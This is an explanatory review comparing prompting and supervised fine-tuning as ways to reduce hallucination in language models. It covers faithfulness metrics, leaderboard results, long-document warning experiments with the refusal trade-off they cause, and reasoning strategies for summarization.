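# Training-free prompting versus supervised fine-tuning for reducing hallucination in language models

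## What faithfulness to a source means, and how prompting and fine-tuning change it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). When people use language models to summarize documents or answer questions from them, the models sometimes add content that the document does not support, or change what it says. Researchers call this hallucination. Training-free methods try to reduce it by changing the prompt, the instruction given to the model along with the document, while leaving the model as it is. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the outputs it should produce. A new prompt takes a few minutes to write, while fine-tuning requires examples, hardware and a new training run for every new base model. Whether fine-tuning reduces hallucination more than a good prompt depends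 on the task.

Take a made-up news item as the source, meaning the document that the model must report or answer from:

> Staff at the Eiffel Tower went on strike on Monday, and the tower stayed closed all day. The operator expects to reopen on Tuesday. Visitors with tickets for Monday can get a refund if they apply within 14 days.

Here are three possible summaries:

- A staff strike closed the Eiffel Tower on Monday, and it should reopen on Tuesday.
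- A staff strike closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, on Monday.
- High winds closed the Eiffel Tower on Monday.

The summary that mentions the strike and the reopening is faithful because the item supports all of it. The 1889 date is correct, but it counts as a hallucination because it can't be inferred from the item. The claim about high winds directly contradicts the item.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an output contains only what its source supports, whether or not the source is correct. Suppose the item had wrongly given the tower's opening year as 1899. A faithful summary would repeat 1899 rather than give the correct year. (A contradiction between a source and what the model learned in training is called a knowledge conflict.) Even true additions count as errors, because someone who reads a summary of a patient's record, for example, wants to know what is in the record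 and can't tell which additions are true.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, repeats a division by Ji and colleagues between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, like the high winds, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified against it, like the 1889 date. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the word "hallucination" entered language research through document summarization, where it meant text unfaithful to the input, and widened with large language models to cover factual errors, faulty logic and answers that miss what the user wanted. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines it in this broad way, as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. The 1889 date is hard to classify under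 that definition because it is correct but ungrounded. The older, narrower sense is more useful when there is a source. When there is none, as when someone asks a model a trivia question, hallucination means a false answer that the model gives as fact.

Two other uses of "faithfulness" can be confused with faithfulness to a source. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* uses "faithfulness hallucinations" as a category for outputs that disobey the user's instructions. "Chain-of-thought faithfulness" refers to whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

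Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design for question-answering systems, helps reduce hallucination by fetching relevant passages and placing them in the prompt, so that the model need not rely on memory. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that even with these passages, models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text. Prompting and fine-tuning are both used to reduce these remaining errors.

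### What a prompt changes

Write the model as a probability distribution over outputs, $p_\theta(y \mid s, q)$, where $s$ is the source, $q$ the prompt, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. The model produces $y$ one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid s, q, y_{<t})$$

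Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Prompting changes $q$, which is part of the condition, while SFT changes $\theta$.

Suppose, using invented figures, that under a bare instruction the model has a 20% chance of following "the Eiffel Tower" with a clause about its opening year, and that an instruction to use only the article cuts the chance to 4%. The weights are the same in both cases, so the prompt only selects among behaviours they already allow. The added instruction works because earlier training taught the model to write differently after instructions of that sort. Without that training, such instructions have little effect.

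Four types of prompt recur in the experiments. Applied to the Eiffel Tower item, they might read as follows.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Summarize this article in two sentences. |
| Warning prompt | Summarize this article in two sentences. Use only facts that appear in it, and add nothing from your own knowledge. |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | Work out step by step what happened, when and why, according to the article. Then summarize it in two sentences. |
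| Reformulated prompt | Copy out the most important sentences of the article. Then write a two-sentence summary from those sentences alone. |

For question answering, a warning prompt usually tells the model to reply that the answer is missing when the document does not contain it. This is called abstention, and it is an error when the document does contain the answer. Reformulation also differs for questions. The prompt changes "When will the tower reopen?" to "According to the author, when will the tower reopen?", which turns a question about the world into a question about the text.

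Chain-of-thought prompting has a slightly more complicated effect than the plain and warning prompts, because the model adds to its own condition. It first writes some reasoning $z$ and then writes the output with $z$ in view:

$$p_\theta(z, y \mid s, q) = p_\theta(z \mid s, q)\; p_\theta(y \mid s, q, z)$$

If $z$ correctly records that a strike closed the tower, the summary has a short, clear statement to draw on, but if $z$ mentions high winds, the summary will probably mention them too. The formula alone doesn't show whether the method will help or hurt. There is some reason to doubt that it helps with summaries. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li et al.) divides hallucinations into knowledge-based ones (missing support, or failure to use the relevant information) and logic-based ones (invalid inference), and it presents reasoning methods as a remedy for the logic-based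 ones, whereas a stray opening date in a news summary involves no faulty inference.

Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, so these models produce something like $z$ without being told to. Adding a chain-of-thought instruction may therefore make little difference.

Extraction before summarizing can go further than the prompt in the table if the summarizing step runs as a separate request and the model receives only the extracted sentences $e$ and a new instruction $q'$. The output then comes from $p_\theta(y \mid e, q')$, and the rest of the source can no longer affect it. The model has less text to garble, but it also can't recover anything the extraction step dropped, such as the 14-day limit on refunds.

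Few-shot prompting is another training-free method, though it resembles training. The user places solved examples, each a document with a good summary of it, in the prompt before the real task. The same pairs could be used for fine-tuning, but in the prompt they are part of $q$, so they take up space in every request and do not change the model.

### What fine-tuning changes

SFT starts from a set of inputs, each paired with a target output $y^*$ that a person or a stronger model has written. For one such pair the training loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the target tokens:

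$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid s, q, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

A target token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the total loss over all the pairs, which makes the target tokens more probable. If the targets are summaries free of outside facts, the 20% chance of a clause about the opening year should fall. The main attraction of fine-tuning is that this chance may fall even under a plain prompt that contains no warning. The change can also affect tasks that nobody considered when choosing the examples.

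The loss measures only how well the model imitates the target $y^*$, and doesn't compare $y^*$ with $s$. If a journalist wrote the target summary and added the year 1889 from memory, training makes similar additions more likely. The loss also doesn't account for how much each token matters. A low probability on "strike", where the alternative is "storm", adds as much to the loss as an equally low probability on "closed", where the alternative is the harmless "shut".

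Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and many experiments use a cheaper form of fine-tuning, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant. Suppose $W$ is a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix, with 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ is $4096 \times 32$ and $A$ is $32 \times 4096$, so together they have $2 \times 4096 \times 32 = 262{,}144$ weights, one sixty-fourth as many. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of this size. Adapters on all 128 matrices have about 33.6 million trainable weights, roughly half a percent of the model.

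$B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ so that the model runs no slower than before. In principle, though, a rank-32 update can represent fewer changes than an unrestricted update of the full matrix. This limit may not matter for a narrow adjustment such as "leave out facts that are not in the document", but that needs to be tested.

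SFT shows the model only what to do. Preference optimization trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, one marked better than the other: the faithful summary of the Eiffel Tower item against the one with high winds, say. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better output $y^+$ relative to the worse one $y^-$, with a fixed copy of the starting model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as the reference point:

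$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid s,q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid s,q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid s,q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid s,q)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. If the two summaries differ only in "strike" and "high winds", the training signal concentrates on that difference, which the plain SFT loss cannot single out.

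### How researchers score faithfulness

A comparison between remedies is only as good as the score behind it, and the four usual ways of scoring fail in different places.

Entailment-based scores use a smaller model that estimates whether one text implies another. SummaC, from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences and scores every pairing. Its simplest version takes each summary sentence's highest score against any source sentence, then averages those scores. AlignScore, from 2023, works on longer chunks of the source and uses a model trained on several related tasks, including fact verification and question answering. These scores take little compute and are repeatable. But a faithful summary sentence that combines facts from two distant parts of the source may score badly because no single passage supports it. Averaging can also hide a fabrication. If nine sentences score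 0.95 and one fabricated sentence scores 0.05, the summary still scores 0.86.

For questions with short answers, many studies use exact match, which checks whether the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. An answer of "the day after Monday" fails if the reference is "Tuesday". Formal definitions of hallucination can have the same problem. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li and colleagues define a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable responses to a query, and concede that on a purely syntactic reading, a correct answer in unexpected words falls outside the set. A more serious problem for measuring faithfulness is that exact match gives full marks to a model that ignores the document and answers correctly from memory. It can distinguish such an answer from one based on the document only if the document departs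 from common knowledge.

Model judges are language models that read the source and the output and give a verdict. They handle paraphrase and facts drawn from scattered places far better than string matching does, though there is evidence that they score too generously. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), has 1,719 examples, each with a document and an instruction to use only that document. Three judge models assess first whether each response answers the request, then whether the document supports its content. This prevents a model from scoring well with an evasive reply. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which gives the judge a pool of hallucinations that human annotators have already marked. The paper reports that this substantially improves automated evaluation.

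Researchers check everything else against human annotators' labels, but annotation is slow and expensive, and annotators overlook things in long documents. They also disagree. If a summary of the Eiffel Tower item mentioned "disappointed tourists", some annotators would mark it as a hallucination and others would accept it as a fair inference.

The largest gap is omission. The summary "The Eiffel Tower was closed on Monday" is entirely faithful and will score well on SummaC, on AlignScore and with any judge that looks only for unsupported claims, but a ticket holder who relied on it would miss the refund deadline. The first step of FACTS Grounding catches responses that fail to address the request, but a summary can address the request and still leave out what the reader needed. To measure omission, someone has to decide what a good summary of each document must contain, and a person or model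 then has to check for it. Without such a check, any remedy that makes outputs shorter or vaguer will look like a gain in faithfulness. Both warning prompts and fine-tuning on terse summaries can easily shorten outputs or make them vaguer.

### How often leading models hallucinate

Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard for summarization. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores every summary between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores under 0.5 counts as a hallucination, so one with a single error can count the same as one with many fabrications. In the results Vectara published in late 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok-4 and the Chinese reasoning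 model DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

General ability did not predict faithfulness on this test. The choice of documents also matters a great deal. When Vectara replaced an older set of 1,000 articles, on which the top models had similar hallucination rates, with longer and harder ones of up to 32,000 tokens, rates rose sharply. They were consistently higher on complex texts such as technical manuals than on simple news, and they tended to rise with length. A hallucination rate therefore describes a particular model, prompt and set of documents, and means little unless all three are reported.

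Vectara used a stern warning prompt that limits the model to the passage and adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The 13.6% figure was measured with this warning in place. Vectara published no matching figures for a plain prompt, so its results do not show how much difference the warning made. The ban on inference may also affect the ranking, because a model that draws a reasonable conclusion from the passage has broken the rule, and the detector may or may not flag it.

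Refusals also make the rates harder to compare. The prompt allows a model to reply that it is unable to summarize the text, and Vectara excludes those articles from the hallucination rate. It separately reports the share of articles answered, and its chart of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95%. A model can still lower its rate by declining articles it would get wrong. For example, a model that would hallucinate on 100 articles out of 1,000 has a rate of 10%. If it declined exactly 50 of those 100, it would still meet the 95% threshold, and its rate would drop to 50 out of 950, or 5.3%. No real model picks its refusals so well, but refusals can account for a few points of difference between two models. Vectara also reports average summary length, which is a rough hint of omission, but it lists no direct measure. The leaderboard is partly an advertisement, since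 Vectara sells both the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations.

FACTS Grounding reports the share of responses that pass, so higher is better. When Google DeepMind launched it in December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest of the nine models, at 83.6%. That score is not equivalent to a 16.4% hallucination rate on Vectara's scale, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and judges and treat evasive answers differently.

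Developers have since released newer models than these. Most of the experiments in the following sections also tested models released between 2024 and early 2026, many of them small enough for a university group to fine-tune. Their absolute error rates are out of date for the strongest systems. The difference between two remedies on the same model and documents is likely to stay accurate for longer, although a warning may well help more with a model that follows instructions more closely.

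## Warnings against invention in long documents

Vectara put a stern warning against invention in every prompt on its leaderboard and published no results without it. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four models on much longer documents, using the same texts and questions with and without an instruction to say when the text does not contain the answer. With the instruction, one model fabricated far less but also failed to give many answers that were in the text, while two of the others changed little.

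### The Balzac experiment

The texts come from 38 novels in Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, which total about two million tokens. To make documents of a chosen length, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili cut the novels into segments and summarized them. They then inserted invented facts that fit the story.

The facts had to be invented because Balzac's novels are in the public domain and were almost certainly in the models' training data. A model can answer that old Goriot has two daughters without using the document. But if someone has added a sentence giving him a parrot called Hector (a made-up example), the model has to find that sentence to name the parrot.

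Each quiz had 30 questions of three kinds. Literal extraction questions ask for a fact stated in the text, and logical inference questions ask for a conclusion that follows from stated facts. Faithfulness questions ask for something the text doesn't contain, and a model passes by not making up an answer. Scores on single quizzes move in steps of ten points, so there were apparently ten questions of each kind. A separate language model graded the answers against a key.

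The standard prompt told the models to give the most logical answer if the text did not state one. The warning prompt added strict prohibitions, including "Do not guess", and told the models to admit ignorance if the answer was not explicitly in the text.

In the main test, all the invented facts were in one paragraph. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili varied the document's length in ten steps, from 10% to 100% of the model's maximum, and placed the paragraph at ten different positions for each length. With two prompts, this made 200 quizzes per model. The table gives percentages without and with the warning.

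| Model and maximum length in tokens | Faithfulness, all lengths | Extraction, all lengths | Inference, all lengths | Extraction, full length | Inference, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, 1,000,000 | 86.5 → 87.0 | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272,000 | 74.1 → 89.8 | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, 175,000 | 83.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 |
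| DeepSeek-v3.2, 128,000 | 86.7 → 91.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 |

The warning improved faithfulness most in ChatGPT-5-mini (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini), which had the most room to improve, but at full length it also lowered the model's extraction score by 17 points and its inference score by 20. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 4.5 points on faithfulness and lost less than one point on extraction. Claude-4.5-haiku also had room to improve, as it made up answers to about one in six of the faithfulness questions, but the warning made no visible difference.

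GPT-5 mini's extra failures were concentrated in documents longer than roughly 60% of the model's maximum length, when the paragraph containing the facts was beyond the first 40% of the text. Because all the facts were in one paragraph, the model probably tended to find all of them or none. The full-length figures come from only ten quizzes per prompt, one for each paragraph position, so a drop from 89% to 72% could mean that the model gave up completely on about two more quizzes. Ten quizzes are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, though its direction is believable.

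A second test scattered ten facts across a full-length document in nine patterns, some even and some bunched towards the start or the middle. Averaged over the nine, the warning raised GPT-5 mini's faithfulness from 70% to 91% and cut its extraction from 72% to 49%. DeepSeek's extraction fell too, from 98% to 89%, so its caution was not free once the facts lay apart. (Each average covers only 90 questions.)

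In one pattern that placed most facts near the middle of the document, the warning lowered GPT-5 mini's extraction and inference scores from 60% to zero, while its faithfulness rose from 80% to 100%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also attribute a drop to zero in another centre-heavy pattern to the warning, but in their data the model scored zero there without it too.

### Why faithfulness needs a second number

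Suppose a lawyer asks 100 questions about a long contract that contains the answers to only 60 of them. These hypothetical results show three ways a model might behave.

| Behaviour | Correct answers to the 60 | Refusals on the 40 | Handled correctly in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57 (95%) | 28 (70%) | 85 |
| Warning prompt | 48 (80%) | 38 (95%) | 86 |
| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 40 (100%) | 40 |

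A faithfulness score is informative only alongside the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly. A program that answers "not in the contract" to every question scores 100% because it never invents anything.

The total can't replace the two separate percentages because it depends on how many questions can be answered from the contract. Here the plain prompt and the warning have nearly the same total. If 90 of the 100 questions were answerable and the percentages stayed the same, the plain prompt would score 92.5 and the warning 81.5.

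The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5 mini's warning. At full length, the model's faithfulness rose by 17 points, from 73% to 90%, and its extraction fell by the same amount. If half of a user's questions have no answer in the document, the warning loses one correct answer for each fabrication it avoids. If only one question in ten has no answer, it loses nine. Few people who paste "don't make it up" into a prompt know they are making this trade, but it may still be worthwhile, since a refusal sends the lawyer back to the contract while a fabrication may go unnoticed.

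A good hallucination score can conceal excessive refusal, even with short texts. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer from a passage, then altered the passage or question, such as by removing a needed detail or adding a contradiction. The mildest alterations left the question answerable. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a similar result from HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark. In one task, Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers, but it refused 56.77% of the questions that had answers.

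### A higher threshold for answering

One simple account of the trade-off treats the warning as a change in how sure the model must be before it answers. Let $c$ be the model's confidence that the document supports its candidate answer, and suppose it answers only when $c$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = P(c \le \tau \mid \text{answer absent}), \qquad \text{answer rate} = P(c > \tau \mid \text{answer present})$$

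A warning raises the threshold $\tau$, which increases faithfulness and lowers the answer rate without improving the model's reading. Better reading would raise the confidence $c$ where the answer is present and lower it where it is absent. In a very long document, $c$ may be low even for facts the model has found, so a higher threshold can remove those answers. If DeepSeek was nearly always confident about facts in a single paragraph, a higher threshold would have removed few of its answers about them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili offer a similar explanation for GPT-5 mini, though they did not measure its confidence.

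The warning's wording may be another cause of some of the lost inferences. A conclusion that follows from two facts is not "explicitly in the text", so a model that followed the warning literally would decline every inference question. This can't explain the lost literal answers, which were in the text word for word.

The best test of the threshold account uses questions without a source. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) let models decline trivia questions about obscure subjects, then made them guess anyway to show whether they had been withholding right or wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini had permission to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right.

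Zong and colleagues also tried a milder approach. Their prompt asked for a confidence score, listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and announced payoffs of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which beats 0.4 only when $p$ is above 0.7. The payoffs therefore name a threshold, whereas "if uncertain" leaves the model to pick one. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 mini did roughly this:

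| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 36 | 20 | 44 |

The milder prompt restored 13 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and did not make GPT-5 mini better at distinguishing them. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number gave slightly fewer errors. On Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, however, the combined prompt beat that ranking, so wording can sometimes do more than shift the threshold for answering. The bare permission was useless for Llama because the model then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

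GPT-5 mini's caution is not peculiar to these two tests. It declined 49.67% of the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of general knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that prompts can avoid the trade-off. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems, using prompts with increasingly strong hints that a problem might be unsolvable. Abstention rose on the unsolvable problems and stayed low on the solvable ones. However, the strongest prompt also included the reason the problem was unsolvable. A warning about a long contract can't include such information unless the person writing it already knows what the contract is missing.

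Finding facts and noticing their absence also seem to be separate abilities. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database, so the correct answers were known. With 32,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about a single document but fabricated answers to 53% of questions about things that weren't in the text. For GLM 4.5, the figures were 98% and 2%. A higher threshold for answering could therefore prevent many fabrications by Llama 3.1 70B but very few by GLM 4.5. This is a guess, because Roig varied length, temperature and hardware but did not compare warnings.

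### How much the wording matters

The Balzac experiment tested one strict warning on four fast, inexpensive models, with one model as the judge. The standard prompt encouraged the models to infer what the text did not state, so the faithfulness gain reflects the difference between encouraging guesses and forbidding them. A question with neither instruction would probably score somewhere in between. The warning was also added to the standard instructions, which partly conflict with it, and the models may have handled that conflict differently.

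A test on novels does not establish how warnings work in other tasks, such as summarizing a claim that conflicts with the model's own answers or extracting only the causes a text states.

A simple instruction to abstain did better in a small test. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, used 50 items, of which ten were answerable and the rest had missing or conflicting evidence or included pressure to answer. Hallucination fell from 30% to zero for GPT-4o and from 38% to zero for GPT-4o-mini. Each model wrongly declined one of the ten answerable questions, but ten are too few to estimate how often the instruction causes wrong refusals. The older GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction less reliably. On 100 further questions with no source, all of which the instruction required the models to decline, it abstained on 62, while the other two abstained on all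 100.

Giving a model an option to abstain can matter more than how the prompt labels that option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines true-or-false and multiple-choice questions with an added "Unknown" option. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" left the abstention rate unchanged, so a softer label would not have helped in that test, although free-form answers from a document may behave differently.

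In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), negative examples in the prompt also made a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, abstain more often, both when it should and when it shouldn't.

Earlier text in a conversation can also greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received a claim before seeing neutral evidence. When the claim appeared as the assistant's own confident earlier reply, Gemma's abstention rate was 31.9 points lower than with no claim. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss's rate was 41.3 points higher, while Gemma's hardly changed. Pressure may not be the only cause, because the user asked for confirmation and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention. A wording tuned on one model may therefore have a quite different effect on another.

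Elaborate instructions can make small models less factual. In *POaaS*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran three programs that automatically search for better prompts on two small Llama models. The resulting prompts, often long and heavily structured, lowered average factuality by one to four points, while small corrections to the user's own prompt raised it. None of these prompts were warnings against invention, but the result is a reason to keep such warnings short.

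Newer models may need such a warning less. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, built a reference work about an invented universe and asked five models for details that it did not contain. In 5,760 responses, with documents of up to 512,000 tokens, no model fabricated an answer. One of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, had made up answers to 17% of the faithfulness questions about Balzac. The two tests used different texts and different prompts, and either difference could explain the gap.

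Eliav also gave the models questions with a false detail that the document could correct. As the documents grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, Haiku went from never refusing these questions to refusing 90% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 15% at the shortest length and 79% at 512,000 tokens. The perfect record on missing details is therefore partly due to reflexive refusal, as Eliav concedes. A warning could not have prevented any fabrications in that test, because there were none, and it might well have increased refusals.

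Other recent models have the opposite problem. None of the 11 models Roig tested at 200,000 tokens kept fabrication below 10%, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to about 70% at 200,000. Whether a warning is worth adding depends on which failure a model is prone to at the document's length, which a small set of answerable and unanswerable questions will usually reveal.

### Tagged-context prompts

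An early way to discourage invention was to ask the model to cite its sources. In *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) put a label with a random four-digit number, such as "(source 3626)", after each sentence of a text, and ended their prompts with "Provide details and include sources in the answer." A model can't easily guess the numbers, so a genuine one in the answer shows that the model drew on the supplied text.

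Feldman and colleagues asked models 1,715 questions with no text, 245 with a relevant text and 1,470 with a text on another subject. Without a text, the models cited 2,445 web addresses, most of which did not work. With the wrong text, they mostly replied that it did not match the question. Only one of 244 tagged responses cited none of the supplied sources, and the researchers reported that the method was 98.88% effective at eliminating hallucinations.

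That figure is not comparable with a faithfulness score from the later tests. A response passed if it contained at least one real tag, even if an invented claim appeared next to it. The mismatched texts were also an easy case, since an article about France obviously won't explain a rule of chess. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's questions concern details missing from a story that is otherwise on topic, so the model has to search the whole document before it can safely say that a detail isn't there.

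## Chain-of-thought and other reasoning prompts in summarization

Reasoning prompts ask the model to work through intermediate steps before it writes the final summary, such as listing the key facts, answering questions about the document, or criticizing a first draft. These methods work well in mathematics, where each step produces something the next step needs. It is less clear that they should help with summarization, because the document already contains everything the summary needs.

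*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight reasoning strategies with a plain prompt. None reliably made the summaries more faithful. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared to make them much less faithful, but that result is doubtful because of faults in the published scores.

### Eight ways to reason before summarizing

Yuan and Zhang ran all eight strategies on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers. They also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. They took 100 documents from each of eight datasets: news articles, chat conversations, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, sets of related news stories, chapters of novels, and tables from papers. The average document length ranged from about 100 tokens for the chats to 6,500 for the scientific papers. They used each method to summarize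 every document once with no examples in the prompt and once with two.

| Strategy | Procedure | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Identify the important people, dates, events and outcomes, then summarize. (This is the version for news.) | 1 |
| Citation | Number the document's sentences. Write a summary in which every sentence cites one to three of them. | 1 |
| Extract, then summarize | Copy out the most important sentences, up to 14 for a long document. Summarize with those sentences as evidence. | 2 |
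| Questions and answers | Write four to eight questions about the document. Answer them from the document alone. Summarize with the answers as a guide. | 3 |
| Decomposition | Split the document into chunks and summarize each, noting a few supporting facts. Merge the chunk summaries. | 2 |
| Planning | Decide on the audience, the style, the length and three to five kinds of information to cover. Summarize according to the plan. | 2 |
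| Iterative refinement | Draft a summary. Score it from 1 to 5 and suggest changes, then revise. Repeat until the score is 5 or the rounds run out. | 3 or more, unless the draft scores 5 |
| Choosing among samples | Write three summaries with the plain prompt. Have a model score them and keep the best. | 4 |

The last strategy is usually called self-consistency. In mathematics, it takes a majority vote among several answers. Summaries are never identical, so a scoring model replaces the vote, weighting faithfulness and coverage at 35% each and coherence and concision at 15% each.

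The plain prompt already gave the model a mild warning to avoid "introducing information not present in the text". The experiment therefore measures what the extra steps add to that warning. A prompt without it might have left more room for improvement.

The chain-of-thought prompt instructed GPT-4.1 to do the identification step "internally" and output only the summary. Because GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning stage, it produced no intermediate text $z$ for the summary to draw on. The prompt was in effect the plain prompt with a checklist added, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes out.

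Decomposition is the only strategy that leaves the original document out of the request for the final summary. With extraction, for example, the model receives both the chosen sentences and the full text. It can in principle recover a fact that the extraction step dropped, such as the 14-day refund limit in the Eiffel Tower item, though the instructions steer it towards the chosen sentences.

### The scores and their faults

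Yuan and Zhang measured quality as similarity to a reference summary that came with each document. They used ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. They measured faithfulness with SummaC and AlignScore. The table gives averages over the eight datasets on a scale of 0 to 100. Where there are two numbers, the first is for prompts without examples and the second is for prompts with two examples.

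| Method | BERTScore, no examples | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 85.2 | 34.1 → 35.3 | 72.2 → 57.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 84.9 | 33.0 → 33.0 | 60.9 → 60.9 |
| Citation | 86.1 | 33.6 → 32.1 | 62.2 → 59.7 |
| Extract, then summarize | 86.1 | 33.8 → 33.1 | 61.7 → 59.5 |
| Questions and answers | 85.2 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Decomposition | 85.1 | 30.7 → 30.4 | 67.3 → 62.0 |
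| Planning | 84.9 | 29.5 → 29.9 | 60.3 → 60.6 |
| Iterative refinement | 85.7 | 31.7 → 31.1 | 60.1 → 59.5 |
| Choosing among samples | 86.2 | 31.0 → 31.4 | 60.0 → 58.2 |
| o1, plain prompt | 83.8 | 33.7 → 33.4 | 65.7 → 65.4 |
| o3, plain prompt | 83.8 | 32.8 → 33.3 | 69.6 → 63.4 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 82.5 | 34.5 → 35.9 | 72.9 → 70.0 |

Without examples, the plain prompt scored higher than every strategy on both faithfulness measures, and its AlignScore was 11 points above chain-of-thought's. GPT-5 scored highest overall, but without examples it led GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt by less than a point.

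The 11-point gap is probably not real. The chain-of-thought rows with and without examples have the same scores on both faithfulness metrics, to two decimal places, for all eight datasets. Their ROUGE scores differ, so the summaries were different, and one row's faithfulness scores must have been copied from the other. If the scores belong to the runs with two examples, they should be compared with the plain prompt's 57.6, and chain-of-thought scores three points higher.

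Adding two examples to the plain prompt also changed its scores by amounts that are hard to believe. Its AlignScore rose from 41 to 89 on how-to guides and fell from 87 to 19 on sets of news stories. Examples can change a summary's style and length, but they are unlikely to shift scores that far in opposite directions. A change in how the scoring software was set up between the two runs would explain the shifts better. The no-example scores for chain-of-thought, extraction, questions and answers, and o1 all resemble the plain prompt's two-example scores, so they may not be comparable with its no-example scores either.

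On ordinary news articles, the plain prompt scored 83 and choosing among samples scored 6. But choosing among samples only picks one of three summaries written with the plain prompt, so its output can't be drastically worse. Citation, planning and refinement scored similarly low on the same articles. Without that dataset, these four strategies and decomposition score only one to three points below the plain prompt on average.

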